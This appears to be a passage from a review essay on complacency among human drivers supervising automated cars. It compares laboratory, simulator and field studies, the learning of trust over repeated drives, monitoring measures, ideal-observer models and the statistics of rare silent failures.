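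Signallers spent an average of 48% of their time monitoring, 9% intervening and 22% in quiet time. Individuals differed widely, even at the same workstation with almost identical traffic. Monitoring took up between 16% and 73% of their time, and quiet time between 4% and 66%. Nobody left his desk for as long as three minutes.

The signallers also monitored in two ways. They sat up and watched actively for 21% of the time, usually between interventions, and sat back and watched passively for 27%, usually around quiet time. They often intervened after a passive spell, so they were still taking in information. Balfe and colleagues suggest that switching between the two is an effective way for experts to limit their workload. This fits Hancock's view that people adjust their effort to the demands of the task. An experimenter who counts only hits and misses would not see this switching.

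Earlier laboratory research had found that people use automation more when they trust it, and that their trust depends mainly on its reliability and competence. The first finding held among the signallers, since those who intervened least reported more trust, but the second did not. Signallers who intervened a lot and those who intervened little differed on only one of the six statements about reliability and competence, but on two of the three about understanding the system. Signallers with more quiet time also found the system easier to understand and had more confidence in its decisions when they were unsure themselves. Time spent monitoring had no detectable relationship with trust.

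Balfe and colleagues conclude that trust in real automation may be fundamentally different from trust in laboratory automation. This is a broad conclusion to draw from a statistical analysis of 19 signallers, compared in groups of five to eight. They compared the groups on 19 statements for each of three activities, which makes 57 tests, and about three of these would reach the usual 5% threshold by chance. Nine reached it, so some of the differences are probably real, but we can't tell which ones.

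Another, simpler explanation for the weak role of reliability is that the signallers all worked with the same dependable system, whereas laboratory researchers give different people automation of different reliability. If reliability hardly varies, it cannot explain much of the difference between people, even if it would matter a great deal once the system started to fail. The signallers and the laboratory participants could therefore form trust in the same way and still produce these different results.

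The result on quiet time may be more useful for understanding drivers. It suggests that people who feel they understand a system are more willing to leave it unwatched, and Balfe and colleagues note that this could lead to complacency in automated cars. But they did not record whether signallers missed any errors, so a man who spent most of the session reading the newspaper may have been complacent, or he may have correctly judged how much watching a quiet evening required. Unlike car owners, signallers also have rigorous training and regular competence checks.

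### Whether the cause survives a change of setting

Defenders of laboratory research reply that a different setting may change the size of an effect without changing its cause. On this view, danger may make drivers check the road more often and privacy may make them check it less, but both act on the same competition for attention that Parasuraman and Manzey described. *Vigilance* (See, 2014), a review for Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, notes that people first identified problems with sustained attention in real combat. This gives the reply some support, since it shows that the problems are not a product of the laboratory. But soldiers on watch are also under orders to keep looking, so it does not refute Hancock's explanation.

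The reply is convincing for distraction, because nobody can look at a phone and the road at once in either setting. It is less convincing for the decline in monitoring over a long watch. If people monitor less well because they withdraw effort, as Hancock argues, letting them stop may remove the cause.

Even if automation affects drivers the same way on the road as in the laboratory, researchers may not observe a difference in the same direction on the road, because owners choose when to use the automation. Suppose that a driver steering by hand misses 10% of hazards when fresh and 20% when tired, and that automation raises these rates to 12% and 30%. Researchers who tested the driver equally often in both states would find that the driver missed 15% of hazards without automation and 21% with it.

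Now suppose the driver is tired for half of their time on the road and uses the automation only when fresh. Records from the car would show 12% of hazards missed with automation and 20% without it. The automation would appear to help, although it makes the driver miss more hazards whether fresh or tired. Over all driving, it would raise misses only slightly, from 15% to 16%. If the driver used it only when tired, the records would show 30% of hazards missed with automation and 10% without it, and misses over all driving would rise from 15% to 20%.

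The reply can establish only that the laboratory result is correct in both cases about what automation does to this driver in a given state. The result can't be used to distinguish the two cases, although the harm is five times as high in one as in the other. Direct comparisons between simulators and real cars won't distinguish them either if the experimenter still decides when the automation is on. To make a forecast from the laboratory result, researchers would need records of when owners switch the system on and what state they are in when they do.

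## The view that complacency is learned and shows only with repeated use

On the third view, drivers learn to be complacent from using a car that keeps getting things right, so owners do not behave like newcomers in an experiment. Someone who has used the system for an hour has had little of that experience. A single session would therefore underestimate complacency, even if the simulator were realistic and participants could choose when to switch the automation on.

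This view differs from the attention account mainly in what it predicts will happen between drives. A driver recovers from a vigilance decrement overnight but keeps what they have learned. If complacency is learned, drivers should start each drive with the habits they had at the end of the last one, and their monitoring should decline further over repeated drives. Two owners of the same car model should also come to monitor it differently if one has had a near miss and the other has not.

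### Phases of use

Dunn and colleagues at the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute divide a driver's time with an assistance system into three phases. In the novelty phase, the driver tries out the system to learn what it does. In the post-novelty operational phase, the driver knows how to work it, has begun to trust it and uses it routinely. By the experienced user phase, the driver has long been familiar with the system.

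The scheme gives one reason why two good studies of the same car might disagree. People who borrow the car for a fortnight may still be watching it out of curiosity, while owners have stopped. Both results would be correct, but the study of borrowers would not show how owners behave.

Metz, Wörle and colleagues (2020), in *Repeated Usage of an L3 Motorway Chauffeur*, give a more detailed scheme with a time range for each phase. The first encounter takes up the first day, or one to six hours of use. Learning then lasts three to four weeks. The trust phase runs from one to six months, adjustment from six to twelve months, and readjustment from one to two years.

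By that timetable, almost all the laboratory evidence, including the 1993 flight simulations and Greenlee's drives, comes from the first encounter with the automation. In simulator studies for MEDIATOR, a research project on automated driving, "long term" meant only a week after the driver first experienced the system.

The phases only describe how drivers change, though, and they do so loosely. A scheme that ends in "readjustment" fits both a driver who becomes more careful in the second year and one who becomes less careful. The learning view can't predict anything without an account of what drivers learn from and how much each experience changes them.

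### What success and failure teach a driver

Psychologists usually describe trust as a feedback loop. Before the first drive, drivers have expectations from advertising, the manual or a friend. They then compare what the car does with those expectations and raise or lower their trust in it. The expectations are based on very little at first, so a single event can change them a lot, but they become more stable later.

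Two simulator experiments in Germany followed this process within a single drive. In the first, 31 people played Tetris on a tablet while their simulated Level 3 car overtook slower motorway traffic by itself. The researchers paused the drive after each overtaking manoeuvre and asked participants to rate their trust from 1 to 7. Among those whose car made no errors, average trust rose from 4.9 before the drive to 5.7 after the seventh manoeuvre.

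After the second manoeuvre, the car reached a system limit and prompted all participants to take over. Trust dipped, then recovered once the automation was driving again. About half the participants experienced a malfunction before the questionnaire on the fourth manoeuvre. Their trust fell from 5.7 to 5.1 but returned to 5.7 after the next manoeuvre, which was faultless. By the end of the seventh manoeuvre, the researchers could detect no difference in trust between participants who had experienced the malfunction and those who had not.

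Another takeover request near the end had a more lasting effect. Trust fell in both groups and was still down at the final questionnaire, after the automation had resumed driving. The experiment ended there, so it is unclear whether repeated requests reduce trust permanently or only for longer.

The second experiment, with 47 people, tested whether explaining a malfunction in advance reduces the loss of trust when it happens. Some participants were told why the system might malfunction and experienced a malfunction during practice. When the system malfunctioned again in the main drive, their average trust fell from 5.75 to 5.67, compared with a fall from 5.60 to 5.13 among participants who weren't given the explanation. Each of these groups had only 11 or 12 people, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

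Drivers may have forgiven the malfunction quickly because it was mild. The car sounded an alert, signalled, slowed down and stopped safely at the side of the road. A participant could correctly learn from this that the simulated car handled its own failures safely, but that isn't true of a Level 2 car that holds its speed towards a stationary vehicle. The experiments therefore cover automation that works and failures that the car announces, but not silent failures.

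They also measured trust only by questionnaire. Reichenbach and colleagues, who watched how people used a fault-finding aid, found that the aid's failures affected participants more than its successes did. The German drivers' trust seemed to recover within minutes of a failure. One possible reason is that the effect of a failure depends on its consequences, and a safe stop in a simulator has none.

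Drivers also learn little about rare failures from drives without any. If failures occur at random at a constant average rate, and a system has run for T hours without one, the highest rate compatible with that record at 95% confidence is about 3/T failures an hour. After five faultless half-hour drives, T is 2.5, so the driver can rule out only failures more frequent than one every 50 minutes. After a year of half-hour drives each working day, or about 120 hours, the driver can rule out failures more frequent than one every 40 hours.

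An owner who decides after a week that the car "doesn't make mistakes" has gone far beyond the evidence, even though every drive so far has supported the idea. The strongest part of the learning view is its explanation of how sensible people who correctly remember what their car has done could come to monitor it less than its reliability warrants. This explanation does not establish how fast the change happens or whether trust alone is enough to change where drivers look.

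### Ten drives with adaptive cruise control

In *Learning and development of trust, acceptance and the mental model of ACC*, Beggiato, Pereira and colleagues (2015) studied how quickly drivers learn about adaptive cruise control (ACC) over ten drives on real roads. ACC keeps a set speed and a safe distance from the vehicle ahead, but the driver still steers, so it is Level 1 automation. Trust rose quickly at first and levelled off by the fifth drive.

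The curve followed the power law of learning, a regularity that psychologists first noticed in people practising skills. Each repetition brings a smaller gain than the one before. For trust, the law can take this form:

T(n) = L − (L − S) × n^(−b)

Here T(n) is trust after drive number n, S is trust after the first drive, L is the level that trust approaches in the long run, and b sets how fast it gets there. If a driver rates trust at 4 after the first drive and will end up near 6, and b is 1, trust is 5.0 after the second drive, 5.6 after the fifth and 5.8 after the tenth. Half of the eventual rise comes with the second drive, while drives six to ten together add only 0.2 points.

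If complacency followed the same curve, the learning view would be a much weaker objection to laboratory research. Results from one session would still be misleading, but five sessions would bring drivers close to their long-term level of complacency, so researchers would not need to follow car owners for a year.

The evidence for a plateau is weaker than it looks, because trust that follows a power law keeps rising, though more and more slowly. With the same starting point and limit but b at 0.5, trust is 5.1 after the fifth drive, 5.4 after the tenth and 5.8 after the hundredth. Between the fifth drive and the tenth it rises by only about a quarter of a point, which a researcher with a modest sample could mistake for no change. By the tenth drive, trust has risen 1.4 points, and a study that ended there would miss the remaining 0.6.

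Drivers may also come to trust a system well before they monitor it less. A driver may trust the car within days but take months to form the habit of answering messages at the wheel. This delay is hard to see with adaptive cruise control, because a driver who is steering has to keep looking at the road whatever they think of the system.

### Repeated drives in Level 3 cars

Most experiments that bring people back for several drives concern Level 3, where the driver may look away until the car signals the driver to take over. In *A Longitudinal Simulator Study to Explore Drivers' Behaviour* (Large, Burnett and colleagues, 2019), 49 staff and students at the University of Nottingham made the same simulated commute on five consecutive days. Each trip lasted about half an hour, including about 20 minutes when the car drove itself on a dual carriageway. Participants could bring whatever they would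 want on a real commute.

Most drivers brought a phone, and more than 80% of them used one. They looked at the road for about a third of the automated part of the drive on Monday, but for less than 20% of it by Friday. Trust began at 5.4 out of 7 and generally rose, and the ratings from Wednesday to Friday were significantly higher than Tuesday's.

On Thursday, bad weather caused an emergency handover, and the car gave participants ten seconds' notice instead of the usual minute. Their trust did not fall that day or the next. As in the German experiments, the car had warned participants of the problem, so they could take the event as proof that it would warn them when they needed to take over.

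The drives were equally long each day, so a decline in vigilance within each drive cannot explain why Friday differed from Monday. Something carried over from one day to the next, as the learning view requires. But most of the inattention was present on the first day, when participants gave nearly 70% of their visual attention to phones, books and laptops. That share rose by somewhat more than ten percentage points over the next four days. A single session would therefore have shown that participants were inattentive, and would have captured much of the inattention they reached by Friday.

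The share of time people spent looking at the road fell by about two fifths over the week, so by that measure the first session looks less adequate as a guide to later behavior. Both descriptions are correct, and which one matters depends on whether the danger comes from how long people look away or from how little they still check the road.

Participants also became better at taking over. On Monday, the average car drifted more than two metres to the left after the driver took control, and it was still out of its lane ten seconds later. On Thursday and Friday, drivers kept it within the lane. A forecast based on the first day would therefore have overestimated how attentive drivers would be later in the week and underestimated how well they would steer. Large and colleagues warn that results from the first or the last day alone could lead to different conclusions.

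Some of this learning may have been about the simulator. Participants drove by hand at the beginning and end of every trip, so by Friday they had practised steering it for a week. They may also have grown used to the cameras. No group made the five commutes without automation, so the experiment cannot separate these kinds of familiarity from experience with the automation.

L3Pilot, a European project that tested Level 3 systems, ran longer simulator drives. In the 2020 experiment by Metz and colleagues, 30 drivers used a motorway system over six sessions, four with a half-hour drive and two with a two-hour drive. The system prompted them to take over at exits, roadworks, heavy rain and missing lane markings, and gave them 15 seconds to do so.

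With repeated use, drivers spent more of the automated time on other activities, especially ones that needed both hands, and gave less attention to the road. They also felt less need to monitor the system. Their average agreement with a statement that they monitored their surroundings more was 0.8 after the first session and 0.07 after the sixth. Trust rose only from 1.7 to 2.0 on the same scale. The first and last drives both lasted half an hour, so here too the change is not simply the effect of having to monitor for longer in one drive.

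The rating results need some caution because the published table compares each session's average with a fixed point on the scale, not with the other session's average. One session's average can be clearly above that point and the other's not, even when the two averages don't differ reliably from each other. Small shifts, such as the drop from 1.6 to 1.4 in the wish to monitor the system's performance, could be due to chance.

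In a larger L3Pilot experiment, again over six sessions, Metz, Wörle and colleagues (2021) let 61 drivers switch the system on and off as they liked. Woerle (2021) describes a similar design that compared Level 3 with Level 4, in which the car can handle its own limits without the driver. The researchers recorded eye movements, and brain activity in two of the drives, to detect sleepiness and sleep. Sleep is a concern at Level 3 because a sleeping driver cannot respond to a takeover request.

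*Long-Term User Acceptance and Trust in Automated Vehicles* (Zerbe, 2021) describes an L3Pilot study in real motorway traffic, in which a hidden second driver simulated the automation at up to 130 km/h. Participants experienced a Level 3 car, including lane changes and traffic jams, before such a system was ready. The researchers left out roadworks, slip roads and poor visibility, which are among the conditions in which drivers are most likely to learn the system's limits.

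The project's report, *L3/L4 long-term study about user experiences*, combines the simulator study, the hidden-driver study and another with automated cars on the road. Overall, drivers who used the systems several times got used to them, trusted them more and judged them favourably. Because this pattern also appeared outside the simulator, it is less likely that drivers were only getting used to a laboratory.

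These results are not evidence of complacency in the sense that matters for Level 2, because the drivers had no duty to watch the road. They may have trusted the system more and looked at the road less because they understood the system correctly. The experiments do show that people adapt quickly, over several drives, when the rules let them look away.

The studies also involved few hours of driving. Large's participants had about 100 minutes of automated driving in total. The 2020 L3Pilot drives add up to six hours, the upper end of the first encounter in Metz and colleagues' timetable. Because the sessions were spread over days or weeks, participants had time to think over what happened, but they did no more driving than an owner might do on one long holiday trip.

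### When drivers have to keep watching

Some evidence suggests that drivers learn the habit of looking away at Level 2, even though the rules, the car's warnings and the risk of a crash all discourage it. The AAA Foundation's *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers’ Experiences and Behavior* combined a survey with a study of people driving Level 2 cars for six to eight weeks. As drivers gained experience, the cars issued more warnings, and drivers in the survey reported being more comfortable without monitoring the automation closely.

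Gershon, Haus and colleagues (2025) found in *Finding windows of opportunity* that drivers also learn the timing of the warnings, so more warnings need not mean proportionately more inattention. But the survey answers suggest the same conclusion as the Level 3 ratings, even though the drivers surveyed were supposed to be watching.

Drivers also describe such changes themselves. *Behavioural adaptation in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (ADAS) use* reports that over-reliance and complacency were common among sixty drivers interviewed in Australia. Interviewees described becoming less engaged in driving and adapting to the systems' warnings. Interviews are good at revealing what people think they have learned but less good at establishing when a habit began, because people who now glance at their phones in an assisted car may not remember how often they did so before they bought it.

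What these sources lack is a failure, and the plainest sign of complacency is an error that the driver catches late or misses.

### A silent failure on the fifth drive

Nkusi and colleagues (*Human Factors*, 2026) came closest to testing this view directly. In two simulator studies, 45 drivers each made five 25-minute urban drives over 9 to 13 days. In one study, drivers met system limits during the earlier drives, and in the other they met none. The automation failed silently for everyone in the last drive.

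Of the drivers who had met no system limits, 86% intervened only after passing a speed sign, compared with 65% of those who had met some. Two drivers in the first group collided, as did one in the second. After about two hours with the system, most drivers in both groups therefore responded late.

According to the learning view, four uneventful drives taught people that the car could handle the driving, and those who had seen its limits learned this less thoroughly. If so, a laboratory experiment limited to the first drive would have found people more alert.

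But nobody encountered the failure on the first drive, so the late responses might have nothing to do with repeated use. Perhaps 86% of newcomers would also have passed the sign before acting, because the failure was hard to spot or because people need time to take over from any automation. The Volvo test-track drivers who hit an obstacle while looking at it had used the automation for only half an hour. The fifth-drive study shows that people respond late after repeated use, but not that they had become slower since the first drive.

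The drivers' gaze gives little support to the claim that they had become less attentive. They looked away from the road about 20% of the time, and this share changed little over the five drives. If experience had been making them monitor less, as it did in the Level 3 simulators, the share should have risen.

However, drivers can take longer glances away from the road without increasing their total time looking away. A driver who looks away for 20% of a minute, or 12 seconds, could take twelve one-second glances or three four-second glances. With the longer glances, the driver can miss the first four seconds of an emergency. Drivers in these studies did appear to shift towards longer glances, but Nkusi and colleagues did not test that shift statistically, so it might just be normal variation between drives.

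The groups came from separate studies, and drivers were not randomly assigned to them, so any difference in who took part or how the sessions ran could have produced the gap. Chance alone could also have produced it, because if the 45 drivers divided about evenly, a gap of 21 percentage points is only about five people. The difference of one collision is too small to count as evidence.

The direction of the gap is still interesting because the learning view is also compatible with the opposite result. A driver who meets an announced limit may learn that the car can fail and watch it more closely, or may learn that the car warns of its limits and wait for the next alert. The second lesson is correct at Level 3 but dangerous at Level 2. Large's participants may have learned it, since they still trusted the car after an emergency handover. In the studies by Nkusi and colleagues, drivers who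 had met limits tended to act sooner, which fits the first lesson better.

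## Do laboratory tests and field studies measure the same thing?

Laboratory researchers usually count the failures that people miss, whereas researchers who follow drivers on the road count glances, phone use and times when drivers take their hands off the wheel. Few studies record both where drivers look and how they react to a failure. In the five-drive studies by Nkusi and colleagues, which did, the drivers' gaze suggested steady monitoring, yet most reacted late when the car failed.

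This is one reason the three views are hard to test against each other. Defenders of laboratory research rely mostly on data about automation failures that people miss, while the evidence on how owners change over time is mostly about glances and phone use. Agreement or conflict between these two kinds of evidence means little unless one measure can substitute for the other.

### What each measure records

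Even a single eye tracker yields several measures of monitoring. *Situational Awareness, Drivers Trust in Automated Driving Systems and Secondary Task Performance* (2019) reports an experiment that used two. The monitoring ratio is the share of time the driver looks at the road, and the monitoring frequency is the rate at which the driver's gaze switches between the road and anything else. The ratio differed significantly between the three conditions but the frequency did not, so a researcher who recorded only the frequency would have reported no detectable effect on monitoring.

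| Measure | What it captures | What it misses | Where researchers can collect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed or late-noticed failures | Whether monitoring was good enough for that event | How often the driver was looking, and how much luck mattered | Laboratories, simulators and test tracks; on the road, mostly after crashes and near misses |
| Monitoring ratio | Overall visual attention to the road | The length of single glances, and whether the driver takes in what they see | Anywhere with an eye tracker or a camera on the driver |
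| Monitoring frequency | How often the driver goes back to check | How long each check lasts | As above |
| Length of single glances away | How long a hazard could go unseen | Whether there was anything to see | As above |
| Hands off the wheel | Physical readiness to steer | Attention; it also means little where the system allows hands-free driving | Simulators, and cars with cameras or steering sensors |
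| Phone use and other activities | What competes with the road for attention | Daydreaming, and whether the driver picked a safe moment | Cars with cameras; simulators, if participants may bring phones |
| Attention warnings from the car | Inattention that lasts longer than the car's limit | Anything shorter, and drivers who have learned the timing | Production cars |
| Switching the automation off | Occasions when the driver took over | Failures the driver never noticed, and the driver's reasons | Production cars, interviews |
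| Questionnaires | Beliefs, attitudes and intentions | What the driver does | Anywhere |

Merritt and colleagues cite an eye-tracking experiment in which people who missed the automation's errors had looked less at the part of the screen that showed the automated task, and two other experiments with similar results. This supports measuring glances in place of missed failures. But in two further experiments, researchers moved the automated task to the centre of the screen, where participants could hardly avoid seeing it, and this did not eliminate complacency. Some of the Swedish test-track drivers likewise hit an obstacle while looking at it. Field researchers who count only glances will therefore miss lapses in which drivers are looking at the road but do not act.

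Field records of drivers switching the automation off are an imperfect count of the failures they caught, because drivers also switch it off for other reasons. Nordhoff (2024), in *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, interviewed 103 users of Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving Beta, both Level 2 systems, about why they switched the automation off. Many described acting before the car could make a mistake. Others switched the system off because a passenger was uncomfortable, because they enjoyed driving, or for no reason they could name.

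A takeover may therefore mean that the driver caught a failure, took a precaution or preferred to drive differently. A failure that the driver misses may not appear in the log at all. If an owner takes over less often in the second year than in the first, researchers cannot tell from the log whether the software improved, the owner learned which precautions were unnecessary, or the owner stopped noticing errors.

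### How often an ideal observer would look

The human-factors researchers Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that a missed failure does not prove complacency. Nobody can watch everything at once, so even a person who divided their attention perfectly would miss some failures. To show that someone was complacent, a researcher must show that they looked less often than an ideal observer would have. Moray and Inagaki add, in a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*, that "so-called complacent behaviour may rather be the fault of poor systems design".

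Suppose a driver repeatedly looks at the road for four seconds and then checks the mirrors or the speedometer for one. At a random moment, the automation makes a brief error, such as a twitch towards the next lane, that is visible for half a second. If the error begins during the first half of a check, it ends before the driver looks back at the road. The driver therefore misses errors that begin in that half second of each five-second cycle, which is 10% of them.

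More generally, if the driver looks away for A seconds in every C seconds, and an error is visible for d seconds, the chance of missing it altogether is:

(A − d) / C when d is shorter than A, and zero otherwise

By this formula, the same driver would miss 13% of errors visible for a third of a second, which is how long Greenlee's students had to see each badly parked car. The driver would never completely miss a hazard in view for 12 seconds, like the Honda in San Antonio. The misses are not the driver's fault, because someone who never checked the mirrors would catch more errors ahead but miss vehicles coming up behind. If participants in an experiment missed 25% of the half-second errors, the formula would account for 10 percentage points, and only the other 15 would need an explanation such as complacency.

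A driver who repeatedly looks at a phone for four seconds and then at the road for one misses 70% of the half-second errors and catches the other 30%. In an experiment with one such error per person, about one careful driver in ten would look complacent and three careless drivers in ten would look attentive. Researchers can still use the number of misses to compare groups, but it is a poor way to judge an individual.

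The ideal observer is hard to specify even in theory. In a simple model, each look costs the driver k, failures occur at an average rate r per second, and every second of delay in noticing one costs c. If the driver looks every t seconds, the average delay is t/2, so the total cost per second is k/t + rct/2. This is lowest when:

t = √(2k / rc)

In this model, if failures become a hundred times rarer, the best interval between looks becomes ten times longer, so an owner who checks a very reliable car less often than an unreliable one is behaving sensibly. But the model assumes that each second of delay does the same harm. That is wrong for a car approaching a stopped vehicle, where a delay of several seconds may do no harm but one more second may be fatal. When harm rises that suddenly, the time available to react limits how long a driver can safely look away, however rare failures are.

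*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* sets out a fuller model for a flight simulation with one automated task. It assigns a penalty to each way of dividing attention, and the best way is the same however reliable the automation is. When the modellers applied it to earlier experimental data, people with constant, highly reliable automation had higher penalties for their monitoring. However, their monitoring became more efficient over time, which does not fit the conclusion that they had grown complacent. This casts doubt on the usual reading of the data, though not on the finding that people missed failures, and shows how much the conclusion depends on the standard of comparison.

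*Predicting Multitasking in Manual and Automated Driving with Optimal Supervisory Control* (Jokinen, Ebel and Kujala, 2025) presents a computer model of a driver who alternates between the road and a search task on a screen. While the simulated driver looks at the screen, its estimate of what the car is doing becomes more uncertain, until looking back at the road is worth more than continuing the search. With lane centring on, the simulated driver tolerates more uncertainty and looks at the screen for longer. The model's predictions about glances held up against both a laboratory dataset and a set of recordings from everyday driving.

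Longer glances under automation may therefore be a sensible adjustment to a car that holds its lane. Jokinen and colleagues warn that this does not make multitasking at the wheel rational or safe. Their model also leaves out how drivers perceive hazards. Lane centring reduces the risk of drifting while the driver reads a screen, but it does nothing about a stopped vehicle ahead, so a driver could adjust correctly to the risk of drifting and still be badly unprepared for an obstacle.

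The ideal-observer objection is weaker for car owners than for participants in flight simulations. Researchers assigned those participants tracking and fuel tasks, so attending to them was legitimate. An owner reading messages in a Level 2 car has no such justification, which is clear without calculating an ideal rate of looking. The objection is stronger for short glances at mirrors and instruments, and for experiments with hazards so brief that a careful driver would often miss them.

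Researchers can also make a missed failure easier to interpret by giving an attentive driver enough time to correct it. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) proposes an experiment in which a partially automated car overtakes on a two-lane road and, without warning the driver, steers towards another vehicle. The cars collide unless the driver corrects the steering, so the outcome is unambiguous, but the researchers still have to allow enough time for a correction.

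### Whether questionnaires predict behaviour

A questionnaire costs far less than a simulator or a fleet of cars with cameras, so researchers would gain a lot if its answers could replace measurements of behaviour. Merritt and colleagues attempted this with a ten-item revision of the Automation-Induced Complacency Potential scale. One item is "Constantly monitoring an automated system's performance is a waste of time". They tested the scale with imagined situations that included riding in a self-driving car and flying a passenger jet on autopilot.

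The link between the monitoring items and the imagined behaviour is somewhat weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. The abstract gives a correlation of 0.42 in size, but the correlation table gives 0.38, and the body of the paper reports 0.42 as a regression coefficient, which is a different quantity. A correlation of 0.38 corresponds to about 14% of the variation between people, rather than 18%. The new items still correlated much more strongly with the imagined behaviour than the older complacency scale (0.08) or a measure of general trust in machines (0.15).

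Even if the correlation of 0.38 held for real monitoring, it would be of little use for identifying which individuals monitor poorly. Assuming both measures follow a bell curve, about 62% of people with above-average scores would be worse than average at monitoring, compared with 50% of people chosen at random.

It is unknown whether this would hold. Merritt and colleagues note that people tend to become more averse to risk when the stakes are real, so they may monitor more in a moving car than their answers suggest. If nearly everyone monitored closely, there would be less variation for the scale to predict. The respondents were also online workers who had to imagine being very busy and mostly knew only everyday automation such as navigation systems.

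Studies that compare questionnaires with behaviour give mixed results. In Bailey's laboratory study, participants who reported more trust in automation monitored less well, but among British rail signallers, reported trust had no detectable relationship with time spent monitoring. Nordhoff cites a study in which Level 2 drivers increasingly did other things at the wheel, according to both their own reports and objective measures, but also reported focusing more on the road. Drivers may be able to report what they do more accurately than how well they are paying attention.

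Questionnaires can still help explain behaviour that a camera only records. In a 2012 conference paper discussed by Aerossurance, Gemma Innes-Jones proposed dropping the word complacency and asking instead whether people fail to perceive a risk or perceive it and accept it. One driver may look at a phone because they believe the car will brake for a stopped vehicle, while another may know that it might not and look anyway. Their glances could be identical, but correcting the false belief would help only the first driver.

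### Why field studies seldom observe a missed failure

Given these problems with indirect measures, it would be simplest to count missed failures on the road. For that, a driver has to meet a silent failure, fail to notice it, and do so in a car that is recording. *Classification of Safety Driver Attention During Autonomous Vehicle Operation* (2023) expresses the first two conditions as a product:

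rate of unmitigated failures = rate of automation failures × share that the supervisor fails to deal with

Suppose a Level 2 system fails silently once every 10,000 miles. This rate is assumed for illustration, and real systems may fail much more or less often. At that rate, an owner would meet 1.2 failures on average in 12,000 miles of assisted driving, a distance almost exactly equal to the San Antonio car's total mileage. If failures occur at random, about 30% of owners would meet none over that distance. An owner who misses 10% of failures would miss about one every 100,000 miles.

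Different combinations of failure rate and miss rate can also give the same product. If an improved system fails half as often as before, once every 20,000 miles, but drivers now miss twice the share of its failures, 20%, they will still miss one every 100,000 miles. A researcher who counted only crashes would not detect either change.

To separate the two, the researcher needs the share of failures that drivers miss, and estimating a share requires many failures. Suppose that newcomers miss 10% of silent failures and experienced owners miss 20%, which is the kind of change the learning view predicts. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power) while accepting a 5% risk of finding one that does not exist. The number of failures they need in each group is approximately:

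n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 − 0.1)² = 196

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% risk and the 80% chance. At one failure every 10,000 miles, recording about 200 failures per group would take 2 million miles of assisted driving by newcomers and another 2 million by experienced owners. If people count as newcomers only for their first 1,000 miles, the newcomer group would need 2,000 drivers.

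If each of the 29 participants in the four-week Volvo trial had driven at a rate of 12,000 miles a year with Pilot Assist always on, the group would have met fewer than three such failures in total. That is too few to estimate a miss rate, so it made sense for researchers to count phone use and hands-off driving instead.

The distance researchers need depends on the size of the difference they want to detect. Telling a 10% miss rate from a 40% one would take only about 30 failures per group, or 300,000 miles each. Telling 10% from 12% would take more than 3,800 failures and 38 million miles per group. Researchers with a large fleet could therefore detect a drastic loss of monitoring but would probably miss a modest one. These figures treat every failure as independent. If one driver meets several failures, or many drivers meet a failure at the same motorway exit, researchers would need more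 failures and miles.

The assumed failure rate matters just as much. At one failure every 1,000 miles, 200,000 miles per group would be enough to tell 10% from 20%. Researchers could also count every occasion when the driver has to act. *Underload on the Road* cites a rate of once every 150 to 250 miles for one advanced vehicle, and at that rate 200 occasions would take only 30,000 to 50,000 miles. But many of those would be system limits that the car announces, or problems that an alert driver sees coming, and neither is a good substitute for a silent failure.

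Field researchers also have to establish that a failure took place. If the car drifts over a line on an empty road and drifts back while the driver is reading a message, the driver will not remember it and the car may not log it as an error. To find such cases, researchers would have to compare recordings of the road with what the car did. Otherwise they will learn mostly about missed failures that ended in a crash or a near miss, and will not know how many failures drivers caught or how many did no harm.

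### How rarity itself lowers detection

In the laboratory, researchers avoid this shortage by making failures frequent. At 60 mph, 10,000 miles takes about 167 hours. In the slower condition of the experiment with 60 students, a dangerous car appeared every 75 seconds on average, which is 8,000 times as often as once every 10,000 miles. Among the driving experiments that Cabrall and colleagues reviewed, the lowest reported signal rate was about five an hour, or more than 800 times as often. Even Nkusi and colleagues, who let the automation fail silently only once in five drives, needed a failure within about two hours.

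Some automation is far more reliable than the assumed car. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* describes how operators of systems that fail once in 10 million hours tend to underestimate the chance of an error and trust the system too much.

These differences matter more because people miss a larger share of the things they are looking for, such as failures, when those things are rare. Psychologists call this the low prevalence effect. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, untrained observers can miss 40% or more of targets that appear in 10% of trials or fewer. The same paper cites miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners, whose targets can be as rare as 0.3%. Those jobs are also hard for other reasons, so rarity may not fully account for either figure.

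People who rarely find a target change how they search. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that when targets appear in about 2% of trials instead of 50%, observers become more reluctant to say one is present, decide sooner that there is none, and look at fewer objects in each image. An observer may therefore search too briefly to find the target, or look directly at it and dismiss it. Glance measures could detect the shorter search but not the greater reluctance to report a target.

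Driving differs from searching an X-ray image because hazards develop within moments and the driver has to respond at once. Researchers have still found the low prevalence effect with road hazards, both in a driving simulator and in a computer task. *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect* extends the finding to severe hazards. This only partly weakens the sceptics' argument that danger will keep drivers watchful, because participants in such experiments are in no danger themselves.

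Expectation also affects how fast people respond. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* compares two experiments in which a warning sounded as a road hazard appeared. Participants took 0.28 seconds on average to respond when every trial contained a hazard, and 1.67 seconds when only half did. When a hazard was certain, participants could respond to the warning without first checking the road, so the gap probably overstates how much longer they needed to recognise the hazard. The paper notes that rarity tends to have a larger effect when targets appear in fewer than half of trials.

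These findings support the defenders' expectation that laboratory tests, because their failures are frequent, understate how much owners miss. Researchers cannot easily calculate by how much, because one target in fifty images is a rate per trial and a drive does not divide into trials. If every mile counted as a trial, one failure in 10,000 miles would be a prevalence of 0.01%, thirty times lower than that of the rarest targets in the radiology example. Nobody has shown that a curve fitted to laboratory results holds at a prevalence that low.

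Frequent failures may also train participants. Researchers have tried seven ways of helping observers find rare targets, including having two people search together and forcing them to respond more slowly. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only method that improved detection was occasional bursts in which targets were common and observers learned whether they had been right. These bursts also produced more false alarms. A simulator session in which the automation fails every few minutes, and participants can see that it has failed, resembles such a burst. Participants may therefore monitor better during the session than they would in their own cars.

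## What happens to attention over weeks and months of everyday use

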